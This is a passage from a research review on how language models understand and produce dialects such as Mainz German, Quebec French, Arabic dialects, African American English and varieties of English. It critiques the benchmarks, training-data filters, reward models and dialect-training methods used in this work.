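Vocabulary is easier to test in both directions. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) studied the dialect of the German city of Mainz, which has fewer and fewer native speakers but is still the language of carnival there. They scanned a 1966 dictionary and extracted 2,351 words with definitions in Standard German. They asked twelve models with downloadable weights to define 1,851 of the words and, in a separate task, to supply the words from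 their definitions. For comparison, they gave the models the same tasks with an English dictionary.

| Task | Mainz, average | Mainz, best model | English, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| define the word | 4.2% | 6.3% (Llama-3.3 70B) | 86.9% |
| supply the word | 0.6% | 1.5% (GPT-OSS 120B) | 58.8% |

The models understood hardly any of the words and could supply even fewer. Supplying words is harder in English too, but the drop is much steeper for the dialect. The scoring is partly responsible for the steeper drop. Another model judged whether a definition had the right meaning, but a supplied word had to match the dictionary's spelling exactly. Speakers spell the name of their city both "Meenz" and "Määnz", so some rejected words may have been correct. Many people in Mainz might also do badly on words from a 1966 dictionary, because the dialect has been losing its distinctive words.

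Bui and colleagues also tried adding information to Llama-3.3 70B's prompt. Given 50 dictionary entries with similar spellings, it defined 9.2 percent of the words correctly. Given rules linking the dialect to Standard German, which another model had worked out from 250 entries, it defined 8.4 percent. But the rules did not help it supply words. Its score went from 1.0 to 0.8 percent, which could easily be chance, and five example entries raised it only to 1.2 percent.

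Facts about a dialect can help a model read it without helping it write it, perhaps because a sound rule can turn an unfamiliar dialect word into a Standard German word that the model knows. To write in the dialect, the model must first know which word the dialect uses. For example, the Mainz word for hunger is "Schimmes", which no sound change could produce from the standard word "Hunger".

Models do far better with Quebec French, which has far more written text to learn from. In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) tested whether 111 models could choose the right definition from ten for 4,633 Quebec expressions and 171 Quebec words. One expression, "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" ("fasten your woolly hat with wire"), means "brace yourself". For comparison, they also used 4,938 expressions from the French of France.

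| Model | Quebec expressions | Quebec words | Expressions from France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 81% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49% | 53% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | 20% | 9% | 32% |
| random choice | 10% | 12% | 10% |

Of the 111 models, 73 did significantly better on the expressions from France and 10 on those from Quebec. None of the eight models given extra training in French was among the best, probably because most of their French training text came from France or from machine translation.

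Beauchemin and colleagues also found that 40 models scored below random choice on at least one of the Quebec tests, and they suggest that training on the French of France misleads models. A simpler explanation for the lowest scores is that those models didn't answer with a single digit, as the test required. Gemma-2-9B got 2 percent of the Quebec expressions right, but only 0.4 percent of those from France. Guessing a digit at random would get about 10 percent of each.

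The high scores may overstate how well the models understand the dialect. Some of the expressions and definitions are on public websites, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Choosing from ten definitions is also much easier than writing one, which the models in the Mainz study had to do. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the wrong options, and some were easy to rule out. For an expression that means being furious, one wrong option was cooking a dish of boar meat.

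In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) removed slang from Australian and Indian English sentences and had seven small models fill the gaps. When given four options, the models chose the right word or phrase 49 percent of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. Without options, they produced it 2 percent of the time, or 4 percent when the prompt asked for slang from that variety, though producing the exact word is hard for people too.

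The apparently enormous gap between understanding and production may be partly an effect of the test, because some blanks have more than one natural answer. In "Far out, I can't believe how much that concert ticket cost!", an Australian could just as well begin with another exclamation. When Dilsiz and colleagues had native speakers examine one model's worst errors, many of its answers fitted the tone or topic but were not the local expression. Australians and Indians would have to fill in the same blanks before anyone could say how far the models fall short.

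### Four scores for Arabic

Arabic allows a more complete comparison of these abilities. Its speakers grow up with a dialect and later learn Modern Standard Arabic, mostly at school. Linguists call this use of two varieties for different purposes diglossia. The varieties can differ so much that the standard, Egyptian and Jordanian versions of "I want to tell you something very good" have no word in common.

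*AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries, from Morocco to Kuwait. It scored four abilities, divided a little differently from the four above.

| Score | What the model must do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| fidelity | answer in the right dialect | two classifiers |
| understanding | translate the dialect into English and follow instructions written in it | similarity to a reference translation, speakers' ratings |
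| quality | translate English into the dialect and write fluently | similarity to a reference translation, speakers' ratings |
| diglossia | translate between the dialect and standard Arabic | similarity to a reference translation |

The fidelity score of an answer is

fidelity = d × c

Here d is one program's estimate of how dialectal the answer is, from 0 for pure standard Arabic to 1, and c is another program's probability that the answer comes from the right country. Even perfect dialect can score well below 1, because neighbouring dialects share many sentences. If a sentence is equally natural in Syria, Jordan and Palestine, c might be a third for each. So Robinson and colleagues also calculated a version of the score that adds up the probabilities for all the countries in a region.

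When the prompt was in a dialect, almost all the models had average fidelity scores below 0.5. When the prompt was in English and asked for a dialect by name, GPT-4o was the only model to score above 0.13, and it did so for only half of the dialects. The models mostly failed by writing standard Arabic, and rarely confused one dialect with another. Fidelity scores correlated strongly with the estimates of d (0.99 for English prompts and 0.91 for dialect prompts).

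The best model depended on the task. The small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 was among the best at answering a dialect prompt in the same dialect, ahead of GPT-4o. But it couldn't produce a dialect when asked in English, and it was the weakest model at translation, where GPT-4o was one of the best. Llama may have been picking up dialect words and forms from the prompt, and an English prompt doesn't contain any. Someone who tested only translation would have chosen the wrong model for chatting in Moroccan Arabic.

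Robinson and colleagues conclude that models understand the dialects better than they produce them. Part of their evidence is that translations into English scored higher than translations into the dialects. This is weak evidence, because the dialects have no fixed spelling, which lowers the scores of translations into them but not into English. Comparing translations into the dialects with translations into standard Arabic would be fairer.

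The speakers' ratings are more persuasive. Two Egyptians and a Syrian rated answers and translations by GPT-4o and Cohere's Command-R+. The models generally did what the dialect prompts asked, so they must have understood the prompts. They wrote fluent Arabic, but mostly not in the right dialect.

Models don't understand dialects perfectly either. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) reports that 19 models with downloadable weights did substantially worse on questions in Arabic dialects than on similar questions in standard Arabic or English. In Robinson and colleagues' diglossia test, the models' translations between dialect and standard were often no closer to the reference translation than the untranslated original was.

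Robinson and colleagues also say that models write dialect as fluently as standard Arabic, because answers that were more dialectal did not get lower fluency ratings. But the models wrote too little dialect to allow much comparison. The top rating was for text that looked like native Arabic of any kind, so a formal answer to a casual question could earn it. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, the raters judged fluency together with naturalness and were much harsher. They gave AceGPT, which mostly failed to write Saudi dialect, 32 percent for fluency.

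Some of the low fidelity scores may be unfair. The dialect prompts included requests to draft an essay question for an exam and to rewrite a sentence for a general audience. Many Egyptians would do both in standard Arabic, so a model that imitated them perfectly would lose points. Researchers could find out what score to expect by having Egyptians answer the same prompts.

### Unable, or just not doing it?

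A model that answers in the standard may be unable to use the dialect, or it may be able to and write the standard anyway. A conversation between one of Robinson's co-authors and GPT-4o suggests the second. The co-author wrote in Egyptian Arabic throughout and, after two formal replies, asked why the model was using the standard. The third reply began with three almost purely Egyptian words, then went back to standard Arabic. GPT-4o proposed in its fifth reply, in entirely formal Arabic, that they speak Egyptian from then on. Only the seventh reply was mostly Egyptian, and it came after the co-author had complained about particular words. GPT-4o evidently recognised the dialect, understood the request and could write at least passable Egyptian.

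Adding examples to the prompt is a more systematic way to tell the two explanations apart. Five sample requests with answers in the relevant Arabic dialect raised Command-R+'s fidelity in every comparison Robinson and colleagues made. Five examples are far too few to teach a model a dialect, so it must have known a good deal already. Examples hardly helped Llama-3.3 70B supply words in the Mainz dialect, which suggests that it didn't know them. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the models tested on Arabic could choose their own words, while the Mainz task required a particular one.

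Elozeiri and colleagues' newer work on steering Arabic models uses only the dialect prompts from *AL-QASIDA*, not the tweets. Those prompts show whether a model's replies become more dialectal, but not whether it understands the dialect better. A model can improve at one without improving at the other. *DiaLLM* found that benchmark scores and generated text changed separately for varieties of English.

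A low comprehension score is often more informative than a high one. A model that can't define "Schimmes" is unlikely to use it properly, provided that the test is fair and the model understood the task. But even a near-perfect score doesn't show that a model can use the expressions it understands. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of "lâcher son fou", which means to let loose and have fun. It suits a Friday night with friends but not a formal business meeting. Whether Quebec's swear words, many of which come from the vocabulary of the Catholic Church, are appropriate depends even more on who is present. An expression's definition stays the same in every setting, so a test of definitions can't detect a model that uses the expression in the wrong one.

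Researchers could describe the Friday night and the meeting to a model and ask where a Quebecer would say "lâcher son fou". That would test what the model knows about usage, but not whether it would use the expression itself. GPT-4o, for example, could discuss speaking Egyptian without speaking it. Researchers would also have to ask both the model and Quebecers to write the two conversations, without mentioning the expression in the instructions, and compare how often they use it in each.

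## Where in training does the gap arise, and can more training close it?

A model that never learned a dialect needs different training from one that learned it but later stopped using it. Llama's failure to supply words from the Mainz dictionary looks like the first problem, and GPT-4o's long run of formal replies to an Egyptian speaker looks like the second. For AAE, researchers have examined the text that models learn from, the filters that select it and the reward models that later score answers. Most measured collections of text or finished models, so their results can show that a bias is present but not what caused it.

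### How much dialect is in the training text?

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched for AAE in 12 public collections of pretraining text, most of it from the web, using a classifier that the TwitterAAE team had developed on tweets. The classifier labelled 0.07 percent of the documents in C4, a collection of 365 million web pages, as AAE. The figure was 0.12 percent for Dolma and 0.007 percent for RedPajama, two other large collections, and 0.0009 percent for FineWeb-Edu, which contains only pages that look educational.

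Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the make-up of the US population and conclude that the collections badly under-represent AAE. The under-representation is real, but its extent is hard to measure because AAE speakers write many web pages in standard English. Even a representative sample of the web would contain less AAE than the number of speakers suggests.

The classifier is also unreliable on web pages. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it picked out of C4. They saw features of AAE in 45 percent of the texts that the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of rappers. If the annotators' percentages hold across C4, about 25,000 of the 60,000 documents with a probability above 0.5 contain AAE. The classifier must also miss some AAE, such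 as a conversation quoted in a long article in standard English.

Dolma's 0.12 percent is a small share, but it amounts to 3.1 million documents. Even if only a tenth of them contained real AAE, Dolma would still have more of it than all the CORAAL interviews that Dunlap and McCoy used. The scarcity of AAE may therefore matter less than the kind of AAE in the documents.

Much of the AAE in the training data may not come from speakers. The annotators judged 51 percent of the C4 texts with features of AAE unlikely to be by a native speaker. About 70 percent of those did not look human-written. The rest, roughly 15 percent of the texts with AAE features, appeared to be imitations by people, including posts by companies ("Ball out by clicking the link below") and forum users ("Put some spect on it!"). The annotators agreed fairly well about this (0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect),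 but they couldn't check who the writers were. In an earlier study, annotators judged 21 percent of AAE texts written by people to be unnatural or machine-written, so some of the 51 percent may be genuine.

The annotators also judged that 24.5 percent of the C4 texts with AAE features reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9 percent were inappropriate for a model to produce. These figures are much less reliable, because agreement was no better than chance on stereotypes (−0.02) and only slightly better on appropriateness (0.19). Another three speakers might give quite different percentages.

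Song lyrics are a less obvious problem. About 12 percent of the C4 documents labelled AAE share a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics can use authentic grammar, but the African American rappers Eberhardt and Freeman studied left out the copula more often in songs than in interviews. A model could therefore learn correct grammar from lyrics and still use it at the wrong rate in conversation. Lyrics and imitations might also explain why some models overuse "ain't". This is a guess, because Deas and colleagues did not train or test any language models.

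### What the filters remove

Developers throw away much of the web text they collect. *AboutMe* (2024) examines ten of the filters they use. Some score a page by its similarity to text the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia. Others apply rules about length, repetition and symbols, or check that a page is in English.

C4's compilers used a cruder method and dropped every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms. This reduced the number of documents labelled AAE from about 447,000 to 281,000, a loss of 37 percent, compared with about 8 percent of all documents. The null copula, the grammatical feature that Deas and colleagues detected most often in the unfiltered version, was far less prominent in the filtered one. Perhaps people who swear in writing also tend to write as they speak, in which case a filter for swear words also removes casual grammar.

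Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, which use trained models instead of word lists. Thirteen gave lower scores to web pages labelled AAE than to pages labelled white mainstream English. This may not be evidence of bias, because a page was labelled AAE if a classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.8, and the annotators had seen features of AAE in less than a third of the C4 texts in that range. If the same was true here, most of the pages labelled AAE were lists of search terms and similar junk, which the filters should remove. Repeating the test with pages that AAE speakers had checked would show whether the filters are biased against AAE.

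The same filters scored text from CORAAL, Twitter and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 rated the CORAAL transcripts above the other two. Most filters might therefore keep natural AAE speech if their input included it, but the web contains very few such transcripts. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, and their data fit that explanation better than a general bias against AAE.

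Filters can disadvantage groups of writers even within standard English. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied the kind of filter used for GPT-3's training data to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from larger schools, cities, and areas with better-educated residents and more expensive homes. School newspapers are mostly in standard English, so this preference reflects topic and style more than dialect. Still, the result shows that similarity to Wikipedia, books and news is a poor measure of quality.

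### False Scots

Text in a dialect can do harm if its writer doesn't know the dialect. In August 2020 a Reddit user discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. (Scots is closely related to English, and people disagree about whether it is a language or a dialect.) *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem* (Rivero, 2020) describes the articles as "English with a put-on Scottish accent". Rivero reported that the teenager had written most of the encyclopedia, but other counts are lower, at nearly 23,000 articles, or about a third.

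There is little other Scots text online, so a model could learn much of its Scots from these articles. According to *ParaNames* (2022), the developers of Multilingual BERT, an early language model for many languages, included the Scots Wikipedia in its training data. False dialect can enter a model this way, but neither source measured how it affected the model's Scots.

Editors have since deleted most of the teenager's articles. Automatic cleaning can help with cruder faults. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* applied web filters to all the non-English Wikipedias and found many bot-written pages, repeated templates and passages in the wrong language. Models trained on what remained mostly did as well as or better than models trained on everything, with the largest gains for the lowest-quality editions. But a filter that looks for templates and foreign scripts may miss an article with Scots spellings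 and English grammar, so finding those articles takes a reader who knows Scots.

### Do reward models mark dialect down?

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for bias against AAE at the post-training stage by testing 17 publicly downloadable reward models. They started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They then used one program to change the grammar of the prompts and answers to that of AAE, and another to respell words to suggest an AAE pronunciation.

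A good reward model gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 models did this less accurately on the African American English (AAE) versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some errors would matter to users. For example, one reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored "1234" higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

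Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that 17 models gave the same answers in both dialects. All 17 scored the standard version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, and by 0.34 to 0.85 even when the prompt was in AAE. Training a language model with these scores would teach it to answer AAE in standard English.

But the AAE came from programs, so the reward models may have been penalising odd spelling rather than AAE. In one answer, a chatbot asks the user to "uploat" some blood test results. A rule about the pronunciation of final consonants presumably produced this spelling, but most readers would take it for a typing error.

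A second test with human-written text supports this suspicion. Mire and colleagues had reward models score 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in AAE and standard English. Six models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. But this test isn't decisive either, because the models scored the texts without a prompt. For a decisive test, AAE speakers would have to write answers to the RewardBench prompts. Adding misspellings to the standard answers would show how much of the penalty comes from spelling.

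Mire and colleagues did not train a language model with any of the reward models, so this evidence doesn't confirm Dunlap and McCoy's suggestion that post-training suppresses dialect. The suggestion is still plausible, and there is now a possible mechanism for it.

### Tracing the bias stage by stage

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) followed AAE and standard versions of the same texts through the stages of a language model. The "tax" is any extra cost or loss of accuracy that speakers face when they use a dialect.

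The first stage is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Tokenizers learn to keep common words whole, so "building" may be one token while "buildin'" becomes three. AAE tweets needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than standard versions of the same tweets. In text from Multi-VALUE, however, Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than standard English. Pan and colleagues' models lost more accuracy on Multi-VALUE's Singaporean questions than on its AAE questions, so the number of tokens can't be the main cause of the models' errors.

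Yang tested the tokenizer's role more directly by feeding nine small models single characters instead of the usual tokens. If the way the tokenizer splits AAE caused the accuracy gap between AAE and standard questions, the gap should have shrunk. It shrank in four models but grew in five, so the way a finished model's tokenizer splits AAE probably doesn't cause the gap. The models had all learned from ordinary tokens, though, so the tokenizer could still have affected what they learned.

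For pretraining, Yang measured how well nine base models, which had no post-training, predicted each version of 1,200 reasoning questions. The average loss per token is

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it)

where n is the number of tokens. It was about 0.56 higher for AAE. Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the models typically gave the actual next token in AAE a probability 1.75 times lower. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining leaves models less familiar with AAE, and it is what one would expect if they saw little of it.

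Another measurement is harder to interpret. During training, each text pushes the model's internal numbers in some direction, called a gradient. Yang calculated the gradients for the dialect and standard versions of each question and measured how closely they aligned, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The two versions of one question scored 0.35 on average, while two unrelated standard questions scored 0.57. Yang concludes that a text in dialect is harder for models to learn from than an unrelated standard text.

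But a gradient reflects the wording of a text as well as its meaning. A model has to adjust in different directions to learn to write both "she a teacher" and "she is a teacher", so some difference between the gradients is necessary. The measurement also does not separate dialect from unfamiliar spelling. When Yang deleted 15 percent of the characters from the standard questions, the score was 0.36, almost the same as for AAE.

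Yang had ten reward models score the same correct answer after a question in AAE and after its standard English version. The differences were small and depended on the subject. On average, scores were higher after the standard version for programming questions and after the AAE version for logic and planning. These results do not necessarily contradict those of Mire and colleagues, who changed the dialect of the answer as well as the question. A reward model's scores could depend very little on how users write and still push a chatbot towards standard replies.

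Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". This is poor evidence that the models favor dialect, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question.

More capable models still lose accuracy on AAE questions. When GPT-5.5 reasoned in writing first, it answered 91.1 percent of the standard questions correctly and 88.0 percent of the AAE ones. Without written reasoning, it answered 63.3 and 59.6 percent correctly. These questions test understanding, not the ability to write in AAE.

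Yang concludes that the bias arises at every stage and accumulates. The experiments show differences at every stage, but a difference at a late stage may be left over from an earlier one. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments therefore can't show when the gap arises.

Researchers could test this by pretraining identical small models on C4, with and without its banned-word filter, and adding transcripts of AAE speech to the training data for half the models in each group. They would then post-train copies of every model, some on answers in standard English only and some on answers in a mixture of dialects. Measuring how often and where the models use the null copula before and after each step would show which choices change its rate, and whether the models leave out the verb in the same places as speakers do.

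### Training on 18 varieties of English

*DiaLLM* (July 2026) tried to close the gap by training. It continued the pretraining of three fairly small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on 18 varieties of English, then adapted copies of each to Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

The text for the first step came from the International Corpus of English, a set of matched collections of speech and writing from around the world. After cleaning, it contained about 20 million tokens. This is real language from the places being studied, but much of it is formal, including court proceedings, academic writing and scripted broadcasts. The corpus has a British collection but none specifically from the north of England. After this step, the models still used almost no Indian English features in their answers, perhaps because formal text taught them little about casual speech.

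The models were then fine-tuned on existing chatbot answers rewritten in each target variety, about 12,000 in Australian English, 15,000 in Northern British and 18,000 in Indian. Multi-VALUE, the program Pan and colleagues used for their test questions, did the rewriting. The models' use of Indian features rose sharply after this step. *DiaLLM* doesn't include a model fine-tuned this way without the extra pretraining, so it isn't clear whether pretraining on the 18 varieties was necessary.

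The last step was preference training, for which the authors compared three methods:

- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) uses pairs of answers and no separate reward model. Here the better answer was the Multi-VALUE version and the worse one was the standard original. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) has the model write four answers to each prompt. A reward formula scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.
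- **GSPO** (group sequence policy optimisation) uses the same reward but adjusts the probability of each answer as a whole, where GRPO works token by token.

For comparison, a second set of models received ordinary fine-tuning and then preference training that did not target any single variety. The training sometimes damaged these models' other abilities. For example, Llama's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 45.6 to 30.7 percent after GRPO. In the targeted set, preference training left scores on general language tasks roughly unchanged.

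### A reward for dialect features

The reward for GRPO and GSPO was

R = λ·D + (1 − λ)/2·M₁ + (1 − λ)/2·M₂

D is a score for dialect features. M₁ and M₂ measure how well the answer preserves the meaning of a reference answer from the fine-tuning data. M₁ comes from COMET, the translation measure, and M₂ compares numerical representations of the two texts. With λ = 0.80, D has a weight of 0.8, and M₁ and M₂ have weights of 0.1 each.

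All three scores are in units of their own standard deviation. An answer that gains one unit of D can therefore lose three units on each meaning score and still raise its total, since 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2. The authors chose λ without involving speakers, by training Llama with three different values and comparing how steadily the scores rose.

The dialect score depends on a classifier that looks for 135 features from eWAVE:

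D = ln(1 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Each p is the classifier's probability that a particular feature is present. The broad models used all 135 features, while the targeted models used only those that eWAVE lists for their variety (20 for Australian, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian English).

eWAVE suits this purpose badly. Linguists built it to record which features occur where, and they rate each one from pervasive to rare. The reward ignores the ratings and adds up all the features on the list equally. It contains no rate from real speech either, so using more features is always better. The perfect Indian English answer would contain all 38, which no speaker would produce. The authors call D a measure of feature density, but it does not take length into account, and repeating a feature adds little once its p is close to 1. What it mainly rewards is the number of different features.

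Multi-VALUE had rewritten text used to train the classifier, as well as the answers used for fine-tuning. A sentence could therefore score highly by resembling the program's output, regardless of what a speaker of the dialect would think of it.

D may also be flawed because it adds up probabilities, so many features with low probabilities can count as much as a few definite ones. After GRPO, the targeted Llama models had an average D of 1.60, which corresponds to a sum of about 3.9. Four unmistakable features would give about this score, but so would thirty features with a probability of 0.13 each. The second explanation fits the other results better. The broad Llama model had a D of 2.95 and a sum of about 18, or 0.13 for each of the 135 features, while the targeted models averaged about 0.14 per feature. The classifier therefore gave text aimed at one dialect hardly a higher probability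 per feature than text that the authors describe as neutral.

The authors checked the answers with a separate program that detects clear markers such as "prepone" (move to an earlier time) in Indian English or "nowt" (nothing) in Northern British. The table gives the number of markers per 1,000 tokens, averaged over the three varieties.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | then DPO | then GRPO | then GSPO |
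|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Qwen | 2.34 | 2.32 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Gemma | 2.36 | 1.79 | 1.69 | 1.44 |

Of the three methods, GRPO gave the highest dialect score D with all three models, but the fewest markers with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma, GSPO gave the fewest, although the paper's introduction says GRPO did. The program found a marker in only 38 percent of the targeted models' Indian answers, 10 percent of the Northern British and 3 percent of the Australian. These are minimum figures, but most answers may still have been in more or less standard English after three steps of training.

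### "Me core values"

The reward doesn't capture whether a dialect feature suits the wording around it, as an answer from one of the Northern British models shows. When asked about the best advice it had ever received, Qwen, after GRPO, wrote that the advice had helped "make decisions that align with me core values". eWAVE rates "me" for "my" as pervasive in the north of England, as in "He's me brother". But "align with core values" sounds like a company report, and someone talking casually enough to say "me" would be unlikely to use that phrase, except perhaps as a joke.

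A feature counter would give this sentence full credit for "me". Changing "me" back to "my" would improve the sentence but lower its score. The reward doesn't measure whether a feature suits the words around it, and its two meaning scores don't help, because "me core values" and "my core values" mean the same thing.

Some of the paper's other examples are not clearly dialect. In the same answer, the authors count "helped us" as the northern use of "us" for "me", but it could just as well be the ordinary plural. For Australian English, they count "youself" as dialect, though it looks like a misspelling.

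### What the speakers judged

Two native or near-native speakers of each variety compared answers to 25 casual prompts, such as what to eat on a lazy Sunday morning. They chose the answer that sounded more dialectal, without knowing which model wrote it. All the answers came from versions of Llama. The table leaves out ties, except in the last row, where the judges had to choose one of three.

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
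|---|---|---|---|
| dialect fine-tuning chosen over ordinary Llama | 48% of 42 | 84% of 43 | 87% of 47 |
| GRPO for one variety chosen over broad GRPO | 34% of 41 | 71% of 42 | 85% of 46 |
| GRPO chosen over dialect fine-tuning alone | 46% of 26 | 55% of 22 | 38% of 32 |
| most dialectal of DPO, GRPO and GSPO | GSPO, 36% of 50 | DPO, 50% of 50 | DPO, 52% of 50 |

Fine-tuning made a noticeable difference in Indian and Northern British English, but not in Australian English. Adding GRPO did not clearly improve any of the three. In the three-way comparison, judges chose GRPO least often for every variety, although it had the highest dialect score. The Australian result is weak evidence because the vote was close: GRPO must have received between 28 and 32 percent, and the winner received 36. The other two varieties give stronger evidence of a mismatch between the reward and the judges' choices.

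When the judges compared answers from GRPO and from fine-tuning alone, they tended to pick the one with more contractions, such as "it's". Contractions are also common in casual standard English, so the judges may have taken a relaxed tone as a stronger sign of a local speaker than an extra dialect feature.

Each variety had only two judges, and the paper reports that they often disagreed. In the three-way choice, the Indian judges picked the same answer for 12 percent of the prompts and the Australian judges for 24 percent, both below the one-third agreement expected from choosing at random.

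Some of the agreement figures don't fit the results, though, so one or the other must contain a mistake. In the comparison with ordinary Llama, the Indian judges chose the fine-tuned version in 36 of 50 judgements. They could disagree about a prompt only if at least one of them didn't choose that version, so they disagreed on at most 14 of the 25 prompts. They must therefore have agreed on at least 11, or 44 percent, but the paper gives 28 percent.

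Phi-4, a Microsoft model, also judged the answers. It chose the fine-tuned Northern British answers in 32 percent of comparisons, while people had chosen them in 87 percent. When its prompt included a list of eWAVE features, it chose them in 60 percent. For Australian English, the list raised the rate at which it chose the fine-tuned answers from 43 to 81 percent, although people had shown no preference. A model judge with a checklist may have the same weakness as the reward.

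The comparison with ordinary Llama was also easy to win, because none of the 25 prompts asked for a dialect. Asking ordinary Llama for Indian English, or adding a few examples to the prompt, might have worked as well without any training. The judges saw no answers written by people, and they could have rated an answer "more dialectal" even if it was not authentic. The 84 percent win rate over standard English could therefore reflect either good Indian English or a caricature of it.

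### A better target

*DiaLLM* shows that training can make a model's English sound more like a particular variety, but the reward gave it the wrong target. A reward could instead compare the model's rate for each feature with the speakers' rate, over a large batch of answers:

penalty = Σ (ln(r/h))²

Here r is the model's rate for a feature and h is the speakers' rate, with a small constant added to both so that neither is zero. The penalty is zero when the rates match and grows with overuse or underuse. In the tweets Dunlap and McCoy studied, Llama used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people and habitual "be" a tenth as often, which gives penalties of about 1.6 and 5.3. Adding another "ain't" would raise the total penalty, whereas *DiaLLM*'s reward never penalizes an extra feature.

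To teach constraints as well, the trainer could calculate r and h separately for each context, for example for the null copula before "gonna" and before a noun phrase. Even then, the model could still write "me core values", because it might use "me" at the right rate overall but in the wrong sentences. Speakers would have to read whole answers, including some written by people, and say whether they would talk that way in that situation.

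This approach needs working detectors and recordings that supply the human rates, and both are scarce. If a detector mistakes "I saw him running" for a null copula, a model can lower its penalty by writing more sentences like that. Better training text would also help, such as the conversations Oh and colleagues built from features native speakers had approved. More recordings of real speech would be better still, but Deas and colleagues warn that collecting AAE without speakers' consent could put those speakers' privacy at risk.

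## Should a model reply in the user's dialect?

A model could use every feature of a dialect at the right rate and in the right places, and still use the dialect on the wrong occasion. Pullum's two shop workers spoke AAE to each other but not to the white customer, and it isn't obvious whether a chatbot is more like the colleague or the customer. A colleague can naturally reply in AAE, but a customer who had merely overheard it would be presumptuous to do so.

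Research on how people adapt to each other doesn't settle whether a model should reply in the user's dialect. According to the social psychologist Howard Giles's communication accommodation theory, speakers may move towards the other person's way of talking, keep their own or emphasise the difference. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, note that people tend to adapt towards the variety with higher status, and that some who could adapt choose not to. A model that copied human habits would therefore not always reply in the user's dialect.

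Serious arguments support each of four policies: matching the user's dialect, replying in the standard dialect unless asked to do otherwise, letting the user choose, and never imitating marginalised dialects.

### Matching the user

The argument for replying in the user's dialect is equal treatment. If a chatbot always answers AAE in standard English, AAE speakers may conclude that their dialect isn't good enough for answers. Chatbots also adapt to some users already, so not adapting to others is hard to defend as neutral.

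Kou and colleagues measured this with 287 requests for help, which they wrote in standard American English and in other varieties, including British English, AAE, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin. In one AAE version, the user mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". The standard version has the same content and differs only in details such as "keeps". They compared the replies using a convergence ratio:

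c = (Rd − Rs) / (Qd − Qs)

Qd is the share of possible places where the dialect requests use the dialect's features, and Qs is the same share for the standard requests. Rd and Rs are the corresponding shares for the replies, excluding any wording copied from the request. Suppose the dialect requests use the features in 60 percent of possible places and the standard requests use them in none. If replies to the dialect requests use them in 6 percent and replies to the standard requests in none, c is 0.1. A value of 1 would mean the replies differ as much as the requests do.

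In five deployed chatbots, c was between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling but never above 0.01 for AAE. A British user who writes "colour" will sometimes get "colour" back, but an AAE speaker will almost always get standard English. For Nigerian Pidgin, c ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, perhaps because the chatbots treat Pidgin as a separate language, and replying in a user's language is less delicate than replying in their dialect. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the ratios for spelling and Pidgin are based on features per 100 words, not on how often a feature appears where it could.

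The open models that Kou and colleagues tested can use AAE features, even though their replies lack them by default. When told to reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2-7B used these features at 57 percent of the rate found in authentic text, compared with 1 percent without that instruction.

The unequal treatment may come from training. Kou and colleagues tested whether preference training with DPO made replies that match the user's dialect more or less likely in ten families of open models. In all ten, the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish. But they added this test after registering their plans, and their planned analysis gave a clear result for only two of the ten. They also compared spelling with partly grammatical features, so the cause may be the kind of feature rather than the dialect's prestige.

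Training a model to match its users can also go wrong. Kou and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B, a very small model, on pairs of replies in which the one marked as better was in AAE or Singlish and the other was in standard English. After training, dialect features were 2.6 times as dense in the model's Singlish replies as in the users' requests, but less than a fifth as dense in its AAE replies. The model also began to use a dialect feature about once every 175 words when replying to people who had written in standard English.

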